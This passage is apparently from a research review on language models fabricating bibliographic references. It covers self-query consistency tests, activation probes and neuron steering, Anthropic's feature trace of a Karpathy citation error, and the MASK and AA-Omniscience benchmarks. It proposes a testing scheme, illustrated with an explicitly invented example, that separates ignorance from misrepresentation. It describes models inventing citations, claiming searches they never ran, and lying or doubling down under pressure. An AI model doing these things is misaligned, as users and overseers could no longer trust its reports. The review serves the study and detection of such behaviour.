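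Direct queries have a similar weakness. Agrawal and colleagues found that models sometimes accepted invented surveys and book chapters as real because the titles were plausible. Most large research topics have a survey, so a model can reasonably guess that one exists without any memory of it.

The opposite mistake happens with real works that the model knows little about. "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing" exists, but GPT-4's answers about its authors had nothing in common. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to produce or recognise a title without having stored the authors' names.

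A model may also have stored the names but be unable to recall them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of those questions reversed the order in which the text introduced the two things the fact connects. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%.

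The models had more trouble answering reversed questions but were no worse at picking the correct answer from a list. This may matter for indirect queries, because most reference styles put the authors before the title, and asking who wrote a paper with a given title reverses that order. A direct query only requires the model to recognise the title. Inconsistent author lists are therefore weak evidence that a model has never learned about a paper. Obscure articles probably appear less often in training text than the Wikipedia facts did, so models should have stored a smaller proportion of them.

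### Whether the model "knows"

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can be said to "know" when it is fabricating references, in the sense that it often gives inconsistent authors for fabricated works and accurate ones for real works. They are more cautious in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, where they call the checks "partially reliable indicators" and suggest that fabrication may be more a problem of how models generate text than of how they learn or store information.

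The indirect queries alone don't justify the word "know", because conflicting answers don't show that the model detects its own ignorance. The model produces each answer in a separate session, and has access to the disagreement only when the experimenter puts the answers side by side.

Direct queries come closer to testing what the model itself can report, because a single answer states whether the work exists. GPT-4's answers to these queries were informative, but they may not have depended on any memory of the literature, because real and fabricated titles can differ in style. In the samples that Agrawal and colleagues print, GPT-4's fabricated titles average almost nine words and its real ones fewer than seven. A model could use such differences to do better than chance without recognising any of the papers.

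Naser trained a simple classifier to separate real from fabricated references using only features of their text. It achieved an area of 0.876, almost the same as GPT-4's, and 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose, because Naser used whole references from newer models and other fields, but it shows that a classifier can reach an area of almost 0.9 without memory of the cited works.

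Style is a poor explanation for the results of the indirect queries, because it could not lead a model to name an unfamiliar book's authors correctly in three separate sessions. Together, the two kinds of query provide fairly good evidence that GPT-4 had information bearing on whether its titles were real, and that it could use some of it when asked.

### Absent, unused or overridden

This leaves open why GPT-4 fabricated the titles. The model may have contained no information that distinguished a fabricated title from a real one. It may have contained this information but not used it when writing the list. Or the information may have affected the list but been outweighed by something else, such as the request for exactly five titles.

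If GPT-4 had lacked information about whether any of its titles were real, its answers would have separated the real titles from the invented ones no better than chance. They did better than that, so missing information can't explain all of GPT-4's fabrications. It may still explain some, since GPT-4 was as consistent about the invented operations research book as it was about many real ones. Missing information also remains a good explanation for the fabrications of the smallest Llama 2 models.

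The experiment can't show whether the information was unused or overridden, because Agrawal and colleagues questioned the models only after they had finished writing. The information could have gone unused because a model can't assess a whole title until it has written one, and by then a model that answers without reasoning first has already put the title in its answer. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in generation, which fits this explanation but would also fit the request having overridden the information. To separate the two, researchers would have to change what the request requires or examine the model's internal activations while it writes.

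Language models can sometimes recognise their own false claims when asked about them separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that they often answered wrongly and then justified with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues think the models made the false claims to stay consistent with the wrong answers they had already given. The same could happen within a reference. Once a model has written a real author's name and half a plausible title, it may be more likely to complete the reference than to abandon it.

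*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a clearer case of a model failing to act on information. The researchers gave models a tool that checks whether a web link works. In preliminary runs, the small model gpt-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 48 fabricated links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. The model had the warnings in its context, so it lacked neither the information nor the opportunity to use it. But a model might respond differently to a doubt based on its own memory than to a warning from a tool. Rao and colleagues attribute the failure to poor use of the tool, because the larger GPT-5.1 corrected nearly all its links.

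### Self-questioning in other subjects and newer models

Agrawal and colleagues' finding seems to hold better for some kinds of source than others. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked ChatGPT 4 and other public models about US federal court cases and found that the models "struggle to predict their own hallucinations". They also often accepted false assumptions in users' questions. This is a particular problem for direct queries, because a question about a named case can suggest that the case exists.

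A model can detect many more of its own false statements if it reasons before judging them. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 21.9% of its own false statements when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. The study concludes that reasoning helps only if the model knows enough about the subject, which could also explain why small models did badly in the original experiment.

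A detection rate alone can mislead, because a model that rejects every reference will detect every fabrication. *CiteAudit* asked models to judge references as real or fake, counting real works with wrong details as fake, and found one model that rejected nearly all of them.

| Model | Test set | Fake references detected | Real references wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Generated errors | 2,475 of 2,500 (99%) | 3,364 of 3,586 (94%) |
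| GPT-5.2 | Generated errors | 2,284 of 2,500 (91%) | 0 of 3,586 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Errors from real papers | 349 of 467 (75%) | 756 of 2,889 (26%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Errors from real papers | 366 of 467 (78%) | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) |

Claude rejected almost everything in the generated set, while GPT-5.2 accepted every real reference there but rejected almost half of the real ones in the other set. A model's readiness to answer "fake" therefore depends heavily on the material. The area under the curve doesn't depend on that readiness, so it is a better measure of what a model can distinguish than a single verdict. *CiteAudit* also found that chatbots did not reliably search the web even when told to, so it is unclear how much of either model's performance came from memory.

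*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar result for general knowledge. It finds that recent models can assess their confidence in what they know and make decisions based on that confidence. How well they do this depends on the type of knowledge and the format of the question, partly because individual models tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

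Consistency also remains a useful sign that a reference is real in newer models. Naser sent each request for references three times and found that 88.9% of the references that appeared in at least two runs were real, as were 95.6% of those named by at least three different models. Under the same strict threshold, 58% of all the references in the study were real.

Checking whether a reference recurs is simpler than an indirect query, since it requires no further questions. But the check may seem more reliable than it is, because papers that a model picked from one of Naser's supplied lists would be both real and likely to recur. It also favours famous works, so a user who keeps only repeated references will lose many of the obscure ones that a literature search is supposed to find.

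### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This removes one obstacle to acting on their doubts about a reference, because the model can draft a title, question it and drop it before the user sees anything. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) tested whether more reasoning leads to better references.

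Researchers gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They ran the test once with reasoning set to low and once with it set to high. A program counted a reference as verified if a database contained a work with nearly the same title, similar authors and the same surname for the first author.

| | Low effort | High effort |
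|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No acceptable match | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Median length of reasoning summary | 74 words | 248 words |

The share of references with no acceptable match fell by almost half. Some of the unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack or describe differently, so this share is not a fabrication rate. The improvement is still convincing, because Mobini and colleagues compared the two settings on the same papers and found a gain in every field.

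Mentions of checking were also more common in GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning at high effort. In one, the model recalled a 2005 article in *Cancer Research* and added, "I need to confirm its credibility". It had no search tool, so it could check the article only against its own memory.

However, papers whose summaries discussed checking more did not have better references. Mobini and colleagues had another instance of GPT-5.5 score each summary from 1 to 5 for how much it considered whether references were real and verifiable. At high effort, the summaries for the 103 papers with the worst reference lists averaged 2.67, and only 52.5% of those papers' references were verified. The summaries for the 136 papers whose references were all verified averaged slightly lower, at 2.48.

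Checking may still help. An obscure subject may lead a model both to check more and to produce more bad references, which would hide any benefit. The summaries also leave out much of the reasoning and cover a whole list, so they don't show whether the model dropped a particular title because it had doubts.

The gain could have other causes too. Only about 37% of the references in the low-effort lists also appeared in the high-effort ones, and Mobini and colleagues point out that the model may have switched to better-known works. Reasoning may also help a model remember real papers. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped models recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

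The length of the lists suggests that any checking had limited effects. GPT-5.5 supplied exactly 20 references in every case but one, a high-effort response with six. If it rejected doubtful references, it nearly always replaced them, yet up to 15% of its high-effort references could not be fully verified. It may have included references it doubted because it was asked for 20, or it may have had no doubts about the ones it kept.

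### As fabrications become more plausible

Current models can still recognise many fabricated references from memory. In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) took 982 real physics citations, left about a third unchanged, altered details in another third and turned the rest into citations of plausible works that do not exist. They then asked three models to sort them. The table gives each model's F1 score without search or worked examples. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

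| Model | Fabricated works | Real works with wrong details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 79.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9 | 45.8 |

Calling every reference fabricated would score about 50 in the first column. All three models did better than that, though Gemini only modestly. They were much worse at detecting wrong details, which suggests they may also miss chimeric references, since a model could recognise the authors or most of the title and accept the whole reference.

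The test probably overstates how well these models would judge their own inventions, because an older and weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote all the fabricated references. A model's own inventions should be harder for it to detect, since whatever made a title seem likely when the model wrote it may also make it seem real when someone asks. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each model about its own titles, but the models they tested are now more than three years old.

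Repeating their experiment on a current reasoning model could give a lower area than GPT-4's, even if the newer model had learned far more of the literature. If the model already drops the titles it can identify as invented, the fabricated ones left in its answer will be those that passed its own check. A fair test would therefore have to include the titles the model rejected while reasoning.

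## Looking inside the model for signs that it recognises a paper

Questioning GPT-4 after it had written its references showed that it held information about which titles were real, but not whether it used that information while writing. To find out, some researchers examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to predict the next token from the text so far. Each of the model's layers represents every token as a list of hundreds or thousands of these numbers. Anyone can record these lists if the developer has published the model's parameters, so most of this research uses small open models.

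### What a probe can and can't show

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one for fabricated references, a researcher collects references that a model has written, labels each as real or fabricated, and records the activations for each. The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where **h** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts **w** and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for fabricated references and close to 0 for real ones. The researcher then tries the probe on references that it was not trained on.

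If the probe works, the activations differ in some way between real and fabricated references. The difference could be a trace of memory, but it could also be the length of the title, since activations carry a lot of information about the text itself. A working probe also doesn't show that the model uses this information, because later layers may not use it. To test whether the model does, researchers have to change the activations, which they call steering, and see whether it writes something different.

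### Probes and neurons for each part of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used both methods on references. They asked nine open models without search access for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, and collected about 108,000. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, and a model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 93%.

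Each field of a reference had its own label, so a real title with invented authors counted as correct for the title and wrong for the authors. The errors therefore include wrong details for real papers as well as references to papers that don't exist.

The researchers trained their probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best of the nine models. Even this model got only 8% of its references completely right when the researchers asked it for 15. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for each field's probe.

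| Field | Correct in lists of 15 | Area under the curve | Best layer (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 0.935 | 46 |
| Title | 40.2% | 0.888 | 64 |
| DOI | 53.5% | About 0.88 | 48 |
| Year | 40.6% | 0.830 | 2 |
| Venue | 38.6% | About 0.82 | 4 |

Some of this success probably comes from the text rather than memory. The probe for the year worked best at layer 2, where the activations still mostly reflect the token itself, so it could have succeeded by learning which years the model usually gets wrong. The probe for authors already scored 0.892 at its weakest layer, so the deeper layers added only about four points.

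Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into the model and recorded its activations as it processed each field. Their probes therefore show what the model can detect in a title it has been given, much as a direct query does. They don't show that the model detected anything wrong before it wrote the title.

A probe trained on one field was also close to useless on the others, with areas under the curve between 0.46 and 0.59. If Qwen had a single internal signal for "this paper does not exist", the title probe should have picked it up and worked on the author field as well. Qwen may have no such signal, or each probe may have learned whatever was easiest in its own field. Probes transferred noticeably better between fields in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, so the poor transfer may be specific to Qwen.

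Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, that were more active when a field was wrong. Qwen has 1,769,472 of them. The researchers calculated how much each one contributed to its layer's output. They fitted a classifier that was penalised for using many neurons, repeated this on 20 random halves of the data, and kept the neurons it used in more than 60% of the runs. This left between 30 neurons (for the DOI) and 224 (for the title).

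Finally, the researchers had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or amplified. Each row below shows how often a field was correct when they altered that field's own neurons, except in the last column.

| Field | Unaltered model | Switched off | Amplified fourfold | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
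| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons help cause the errors, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Amplifying them did a lot of damage, but the researchers never amplified random neurons for comparison, and amplifying any set of neurons fourfold might do the same. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the number of correct author lists to zero, so the damage was not limited to titles.

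Switching the neurons off made titles and authors more accurate than in the unaltered model, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues slightly less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the gains were only six or seven titles and about six author lists. Switching off equally small sets of random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, so a gain of six points could easily be noise.

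### Whether the text alone would do as well

A probe's score is hard to interpret unless we know how well a classifier could do without the activations. Naser's classifier, which used only the text of references, reached 0.876. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to the detection of made-up identifiers. They gave two small models the name and description of a hacking technique or software weakness, asked for its code in a public catalogue, and checked whether the code they gave existed.

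For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier that saw only the code reached an area of 0.983. The researchers then combined everything available from outside the model, including the full answer, the prompt, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding the activations to this combination raised the area by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.029 and 0.060.

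The activations may add more for references than they did for these codes. The classifier had almost no room to improve, and because the same code could appear in both its training and test data, it could have memorised which codes were invalid. Titles vary too much to be memorised in this way. But the result shows that a probe can score very highly while revealing little beyond what an outsider could have worked out from the answer.

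Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. When a probe built on one model processed text from a different model, its area under the ROC curve was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The model processing the text has no access to the internal state of the model that wrote it, so the probes must depend mostly on how the processing model represents the finished text. That representation may well involve real knowledge of the subject, but it doesn't show whether the model that wrote the text was uncertain.

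### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Steering gives better evidence that models use some of this information. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once.

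Some patterns were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. For example, a pattern for known names responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names responded to "Turquoise Submarine". The patterns distinguished known from unknown names in all four subjects.

The researchers next asked the smaller chat model, Gemma 2 2B, 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer nearly all of them when they strengthened the pattern for unknown names, and declined much less often when they removed it. When they strengthened the pattern for known names, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The patterns came from the model before its chat training, so that training seems to have connected refusals to a signal that was already there.

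The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they are better evidence that the signal can control refusals than of how much it normally does.

In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

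Anthropic's explanation has the following steps:

1. Any question to the chatbot activates a group of "can't answer" features, which are patterns like those that Ferrando and colleagues found. They push the model towards declining.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Batson's, strengthens these features, and the model declines.
3. Karpathy's name instead activates features for known names and known answers, though only weakly.
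4. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model starts to answer.
5. The model now needs a title. If it can't recall one of Karpathy's papers, it produces one that fits what it associates with Karpathy, which is deep learning.

Anthropic tested this by altering the features. When it strongly suppressed the "known" features in the Karpathy question, the model eventually declined to answer. When it activated them in the Batson question, the model made up an answer.

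The ImageNet paper exists, so the answer is a bibliographic error rather than a fabricated reference. The same steps would presumably produce a fabricated title if there were no famous paper for the model to name. They could also apply when someone requests papers on a topic, since the model is familiar with most topics people ask about, but the Karpathy example doesn't test this.

None of the steps requires an intention to deceive. Before it produces a title, the model checks only whether Karpathy is familiar, not whether it can recall one of his papers. It doesn't then compare the title with a memory of his publications, find that it is false and give it anyway. A model can therefore have a working safeguard against guessing and still guess when it is familiar with a person but can't recall a paper by them.

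This is a plausible but incomplete account of one answer. Anthropic had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. The trace also doesn't rule out that other parts of the model represented uncertainty about the title.

Some evidence suggests that models do carry more specific information. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, point out that a model's knowledge of a person or film is usually partial. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names in their data, Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one fact and missed at least one other. They therefore trained probes to predict whether the model would recall a particular fact, using activations from just before the answer. The probes for Gemma 2 2B had an average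 area under the curve of 0.896.

If this extends to references, the model might have had reason to doubt what it wrote about Karpathy's papers even though it recognised his name. But the test was easier than that case. A fact counted as known if the correct tokens mostly ranked among the model's 500 most likely, and as forgotten if they mostly ranked in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. This left out many of the borderline cases, where a warning would be most useful.

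### Recall is not the same as truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual prompts, such as asking for a person's birthplace. For every wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produced the answer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

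A large change meant that the error came from something the model associated with the subject. For example, the model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. A small change meant that the model had produced a plausible answer while relying little on the name, as it might when giving a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

| Method | Errors with little link to the subject | Errors from a learned association |
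|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probe was very good at telling correct answers from errors that weren't based on any association, but much worse at telling them from errors based on a real but misleading one. The probability the model assigned to its answer didn't help distinguish this second kind of error from correct answers.

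Some of this difference comes from the method, because Cheang and colleagues defined associated errors as those that resembled correct answers on an internal measure. An area of 0.69 also means the probe still detected some difference. Associated errors were fairly rare, at 1,406 of 8,787 wrong answers (16%). Even for the most popular subjects, they made up 14% of all answers, compared with 34% for unassociated errors.

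This suggests that a probe should be good at detecting an invented paper on an obscure subject, where the model has little to recall. It may miss the Karpathy answer, or a chimeric reference that combines a real author with a similar real title. In these cases the model may have no internal sign that anything is wrong, which makes error a better explanation than misrepresentation. The activations do seem to reflect when a title has little connection to anything the model has learned, and the model could in principle use that information to abstain.

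### Detection as models grow

If larger models fabricate less, the fabrications that remain might be the hardest to detect. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* by training models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. They used data from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They therefore knew exactly which facts each model had seen, and could count any answer that did not match the data as a hallucination.

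Hron and colleagues found that larger models trained for longer hallucinated less. With the smallest dataset, the rate fell to about 5% on facts the models had seen in training. The researchers then retrained copies of each model to detect its wrong answers. Detectors for larger models scored worse, and the researchers concluded that the remaining hallucinations were harder to detect.

Their measure makes this conclusion doubtful. It combines recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how common hallucinations are:

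precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*)),

where *q* is the share of answers that are hallucinations, *r* is the recall, and *f* is the share of correct answers that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half of all answers are hallucinations, its precision is 94%. If only 5% are, its precision falls to 46%, although the detector is exactly as good at telling the two apart.

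Hron and colleagues' measure depends on the hallucination rate, although they treat it as independent. They do accept that the imbalance between correct and wrong answers strongly affected their detectors. At least part of the decline would have appeared even if the larger models' hallucinations were no harder to recognise. The decline still matters to users, who would face more false alarms for every fabrication caught.

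The area under the ROC curve doesn't have this problem, and newer studies that use it find little sign of a decline. In the table, the Pythia and Gemma results come from Tamoyan and colleagues, and the Llama results come from the linear probes of Obeso and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, so the figures can be compared only within each model family.

| Model | Parameters | Area under the curve |
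|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.55 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.84 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.86 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.87 |

The smallest Pythia model has almost no usable signal. Above about a billion parameters, the signal is strong and changes little with size. Obeso and colleagues found that every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, which does support Hron's conclusion. They suggest that a larger model may state correct facts that a smaller one doesn't know, so a probe on the smaller model can't recognise them as correct.

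Even the best probes miss many invented details. Obeso and colleagues got better results when they also made small adjustments to the model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, this version caught 72% of invented details in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. These figures are uncertain because another model, Claude Sonnet 4, supplied the labels. In a separate check, Claude missed about a fifth of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16% of the details they had left unchanged.

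These results may not carry over to the strongest current models, which know far more of the literature and often reason before they answer. Such a model may already drop the titles that a probe would flag. Its remaining fabrications would then be mostly those based on misleading associations, which are the ones probes detect poorly. Outside researchers can't easily check this, because the developers of most of these models don't publish the parameters.

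## Deciding whether a fabrication shows ignorance or misrepresentation

Without access to a model's activations, testers have to judge from what it writes. They can learn little about its honesty from one fabricated reference, but more by changing the conditions and comparing what the model does. The table lists five tests for references that a search has already shown to be fabricated.

| Test | Result | What it supports |
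|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally about the work in fresh sessions | The model always accepts it | Ignorance |
| | Its answers conflict | No settled belief, so probably guessing |
| | It always rejects the work or says it can't tell | The model holds information that should have stopped it |
| Allow fewer references | Fabricated ones disappear and real ones stay | The model can act on its doubts |
| | Nothing changes | Ignorance, or information the model doesn't use |
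| Add pressure to supply references | Fabrication rises while neutral answers stay the same | Misrepresentation |
| Look for claims of having checked | The model reports a search it never ran | Misrepresentation, at least of the search |
| Challenge the reference | The model withdraws it | Very little |
| | The model defends it with new details | Possible misrepresentation, if it rejects the work elsewhere |

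### Running the tests

The neutral question should allow the model to answer that the work exists, that it doesn't, or that it can't tell. A model that consistently answers that it can't tell, but presented the reference as real, has also misrepresented it. Testers should ask the same question about the real references in the list, because a model that rejects nearly every reference would seem to recognize its fabrications even if it couldn't distinguish them from real work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected nearly everything in one of *CiteAudit*'s test sets.

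The effect of allowing fewer references is hard to measure because fabricated titles often don't recur when someone repeats a request, so the absence of one from a second list proves little. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a method that could help. To study destructive actions in coding, Anthropic's researchers cut off records of earlier sessions just before a model did something destructive, and had several models continue from that point. A tester could cut off a reference list just before a fabricated entry, have the model continue it ten times, and then repeat this with a request that allows gaps. The tester could then compare how often the model fabricates a reference at that point under each request.

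Outsiders can't easily do this with recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, the company generally doesn't let them start a model partway through its own answer. They can still compare whole lists.

Pressure should penalize the model more for leaving a gap, but it shouldn't make the task harder. For example, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the chatbot, which users don't normally see) could state that any answer with fewer than five sources is unacceptable. It shouldn't ask for more references or a more obscure subject, because either could increase fabrication through ignorance alone. It also shouldn't say that suitable papers exist, since that might change what the model believes.

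The tester compares the model's claim that it checked a citation with the record of the tools it used. This is the only one of the five tests that doesn't depend on what the model learned in training.

Challenging a model about a reference is the weakest test, since the model may withdraw it only because the user doubts it. Testers should therefore challenge real references too. If the model withdraws half of those, its admissions mostly reflect deference. When the model defends a reference, its answer can be more useful because it often contains new, checkable claims, such as that it has just found the article in PubMed.

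### An example with 100 references

The following figures are invented to show the method. Suppose a model without search answers 20 requests for five references each. Sixty of the 100 references exist and 40 are fabricated. The tester asks about each reference three times in fresh sessions. The model consistently accepts 11 of the fabricated ones, gives conflicting answers about 14, and consistently rejects the other 15 or says it can't tell.

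The tester then replays each list from just before the fabricated entry, with a request that allows gaps. If the model rejected a reference earlier and now leaves its place empty, the tester adds pressure and replays the list again. If the model then fills the place, the tester asks the neutral question about the new reference too. Finally, the tester looks for false claims of having checked.

| Neutral answers | When the request allows gaps | Further evidence | References | Verdict |
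|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Fabricates | None | 9 | Ignorance |
| Accepts | Leaves a gap | None | 2 | Undecided |
| Conflict | Fabricates | None | 4 | Ignorance |
| Conflict | Leaves a gap | None | 10 | Careless guessing |
| Rejects or can't tell | Leaves a gap | Still leaves a gap under pressure | 3 | Careless guessing |
| Rejects or can't tell | Leaves a gap | Fabricates under pressure, then rejects the result | 6 | Suspected misrepresentation |
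| Rejects or can't tell | Fabricates | Claimed to have checked the list | 2 | Suspected misrepresentation |
| Rejects or can't tell | Fabricates | None | 4 | Undecided |

The totals are 13 cases of ignorance, 13 of careless guessing, eight of suspected misrepresentation and six undecided.

"Careless guessing" covers references that the model would have left out if the request had made clear that it could. Nothing suggests that the model weighed a doubt and ignored it. In three cases it rejected the work when asked, but one sentence permitting it to leave the reference out stopped it from fabricating, even under pressure. The original request most likely never led it to consider whether the paper existed.

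The last four references remain undecided because the model could have rejected them afterwards without ever having doubted them while writing. The two that the model accepted but then left out are puzzling, though it may have switched to a shorter list.

Real references provide a check on the verdicts. Suppose the model also rejected six of the 60 real references, or 10%. At that rate, it would reject about four of the 40 fabricated ones even if it knew nothing about them. That is roughly a quarter of the 15 it did reject, so perhaps two of the eight suspected cases are due to chance.

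A tester who can only compare whole lists would get a cruder result. Suppose that allowing gaps reduces the totals from 60 real references and 40 fabricated ones to 54 and 19. If the model had dropped those 27 references at random, about 16 would have been real and 11 fabricated, but it dropped six real ones and 21 fabricated ones. It therefore had usable information about which references to leave out, though the tester can't tell from the totals which fabrications that information covered.

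This model's ordinary fabrication rate would be 40%. Another model could have the same rate with all 40 fabricated references in the ignorance rows. The first model could also learn more papers and cut its rate to 15% while still producing all eight suspected misrepresentations. The rate doesn't measure misrepresentation because testers calculate it by checking the model's references against a library catalogue. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between what a model asserts and what it would say without pressure, so a tester needs two measurements of the same model to find it.

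### How MASK separates belief from assertion

The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures both a model's beliefs and its statements under pressure. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because, as Ren and colleagues argue, many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief the model gave when asked neutrally, whether or not that belief is true.

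*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six categories, which cover more than 1,500 examples. None is specifically about references, but each could be adapted to them, as the last column suggests.

| Category | What the model faces | A possible version for references |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | A situation that encourages it to deny a well-documented fact | A client wants to cite a paper that the model says doesn't exist |
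| Situation-provided facts | Private instructions that give it the facts and encourage a false account | Instructions say a search found no such paper, but ask for the citation anyway |
| Doubling down | A follow-up about a falsehood it has already told | A user questions a reference it invented |
| Fabricated statistics | An opportunity to invent or alter figures | A user wants a figure with a source attached |
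| Continuations | A draft containing falsehoods, with a request to continue | The draft already cites nonexistent works |
| Disinformation | A request to write misinformation | The article needs convincing sources |

The version with private instructions would be the cleanest test because the model wouldn't have to remember anything. MASK doesn't ask about beliefs in this category, since the prompt contains the facts. But this version would test whether a model will pass on a fabricated reference, which is different from why it invents one.

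MASK would also miss some misrepresentation in closed-book references. It counts lies only where a model has a settled belief, so a model with no information about obscure papers could invent every reference and still get a perfect score. A version of MASK for references would need to treat a consistent "I can't tell" as a belief that an invented reference can contradict.

Recent Claude models rarely lie on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, gives an honesty rate of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The honesty rate is the share of prompts on which the model didn't contradict its own belief, so a refusal counts as honest. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. So newer models aren't reliably more honest under pressure, which is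 consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that more accurate models weren't more honest.

### Knowing more and guessing more

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separates how much a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know. The model answers factual questions on about 40 topics without search, and each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. If *C*, *I* and *A* are the numbers of each, then

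accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *I* + *A*),

hallucination rate = *I* / (*I* + *A*).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or abstained from answering. A net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero.

*Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, had the best accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience. But it ranked only 15th on the second measure, because 14 other models were less likely to guess when they didn't know an answer.

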